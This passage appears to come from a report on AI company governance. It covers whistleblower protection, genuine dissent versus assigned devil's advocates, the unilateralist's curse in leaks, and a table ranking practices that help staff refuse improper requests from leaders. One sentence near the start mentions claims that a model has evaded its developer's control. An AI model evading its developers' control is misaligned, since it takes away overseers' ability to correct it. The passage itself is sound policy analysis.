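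Legal protection also depends on the competence of the office that receives the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that California's attorney general needs staff who can understand and test a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control. The office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Without that expertise, American insiders might take their concerns to Europe, which has opened its own reporting channel. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand its proposals for whistleblowers.

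Company policies can fill some of the gaps sooner. OpenAI backed down over Daniel Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in shares after press coverage, but employees shouldn't have to rely on the press. A company could promise in writing never to cancel vested shares over criticism, pay for an employee's independent legal advice, and state which outside evaluators staff may talk to and about what. Clear rules on outside contacts might have prevented the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, or at least made it clear who was right.

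### Assigned and genuine dissenters

Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan in meetings. This seems to work less well than real disagreement, though it is easy and polite and spares colleagues from having to object themselves. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three. In related research, Nemeth's team found that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

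People may take a genuine dissenter more seriously than an assigned devil's advocate because she has something to lose and might not give in. Everyone knows that the devil's advocate will stop objecting when the meeting ends. A leader could even assign the role to a loyal deputy just so he can tell the board that he considered the objections.

These experiments studied how groups think about a problem, not whether people refuse orders. They support keeping members on important committees who actually disagree with the chief executive's strategy, though this makes the committees somewhat slower and less harmonious. Devil's advocates may still be useful for practice, such as a drill in which an executive makes an improper request and staff have to find the right person to call.

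### Leaks, obstruction and mistaken certainty

Executives have good reasons to worry about hiring people who are proud of having defied a boss. Such people might leak secrets, slow down work they dislike, or act on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Landier and colleagues' model supports the worry about slowed work, because in it too much disagreement leaves a leader unable to complete some projects. Ilya Sutskever's memo supports the worry about mistaken suspicions, because he helped remove a chief executive partly on the basis of claims he had not checked with the people involved.

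Even careful staff would also often refuse by mistake, because most unusual requests are proper. Suppose executives make 1,000 unusual requests a year, of which two are improper, and staff refuse 90 percent of the improper ones and 5 percent of the proper ones. They would refuse about two improper requests and 50 proper ones, so more than nineteen in twenty refusals would be mistaken. The company could hardly function if each refusal led to a standoff or a call to a journalist, but if each meant waiting an hour for a second person's approval, the mistaken ones would add only about 50 hours of delay a year.

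Leaks are different because one person's mistake is enough to make a secret public. If 100 employees know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 63 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A mistaken refusal is much easier to correct, since the board can explain why the request was proper or give the task to someone else. A company should therefore make it very easy to refuse a request and refer it upward, but expect staff to have much stronger evidence before they disclose anything to the public. That expectation is reasonable only if the internal and legal routes work.

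The grounds for refusal should also be narrow. Misuse justifies refusal, but an employee who merely thinks a release is premature should object and then either do the work or ask to move. The interview scoring rule helps because it rewards checking the facts and responding proportionately, so someone who instinctively fights every boss would probably fail.

### Ranking by strength of evidence

The ranking below depends on how good the research is and how closely the situations studied resemble an employee refusing a powerful leader, and few studies are strong on both.

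| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent control over audit, safety and security staff | Large studies of fraud and of boards | Concerns financial misconduct and audit committees |
| 2 | Structured questions about past conduct, with written scoring | Many studies of job performance, plus experiments on faking | Did not measure refusal |
| 3 | Promotion panels | Studies showing harm from a chief executive's appointees | Did not test panels as a remedy |
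| 4 | Protection for people who report | Surveys on fear of retaliation and real decisions | New AI laws have little record |
| 5 | Genuine dissenters in place of devil's advocates | Laboratory experiments | Concerns the quality of thinking |
| 6 | Outside interviewers and several networks | Rivera's interviews and observation | No comparison of alternatives |
| 7 | Formal dissent channels | Some well-known cases | Policy seldom changed |
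| 8 | Career reviews, anonymous surveys and a written duty | Mostly reasoning from related research | Little direct evidence |

The top two places could reasonably be swapped. There is more research on interviews, and its findings are more consistent, but the fraud studies measured leaders doing wrong with other people's help, which is much closer to the problem.

A low-ranked practice is still worth including if it is easy to adopt. For example, a rule that nobody may switch off a log without a board committee's signature has almost no research behind it, but a company could adopt it within a week, and it would help Ruth more directly than any improvement to the company's interviews.
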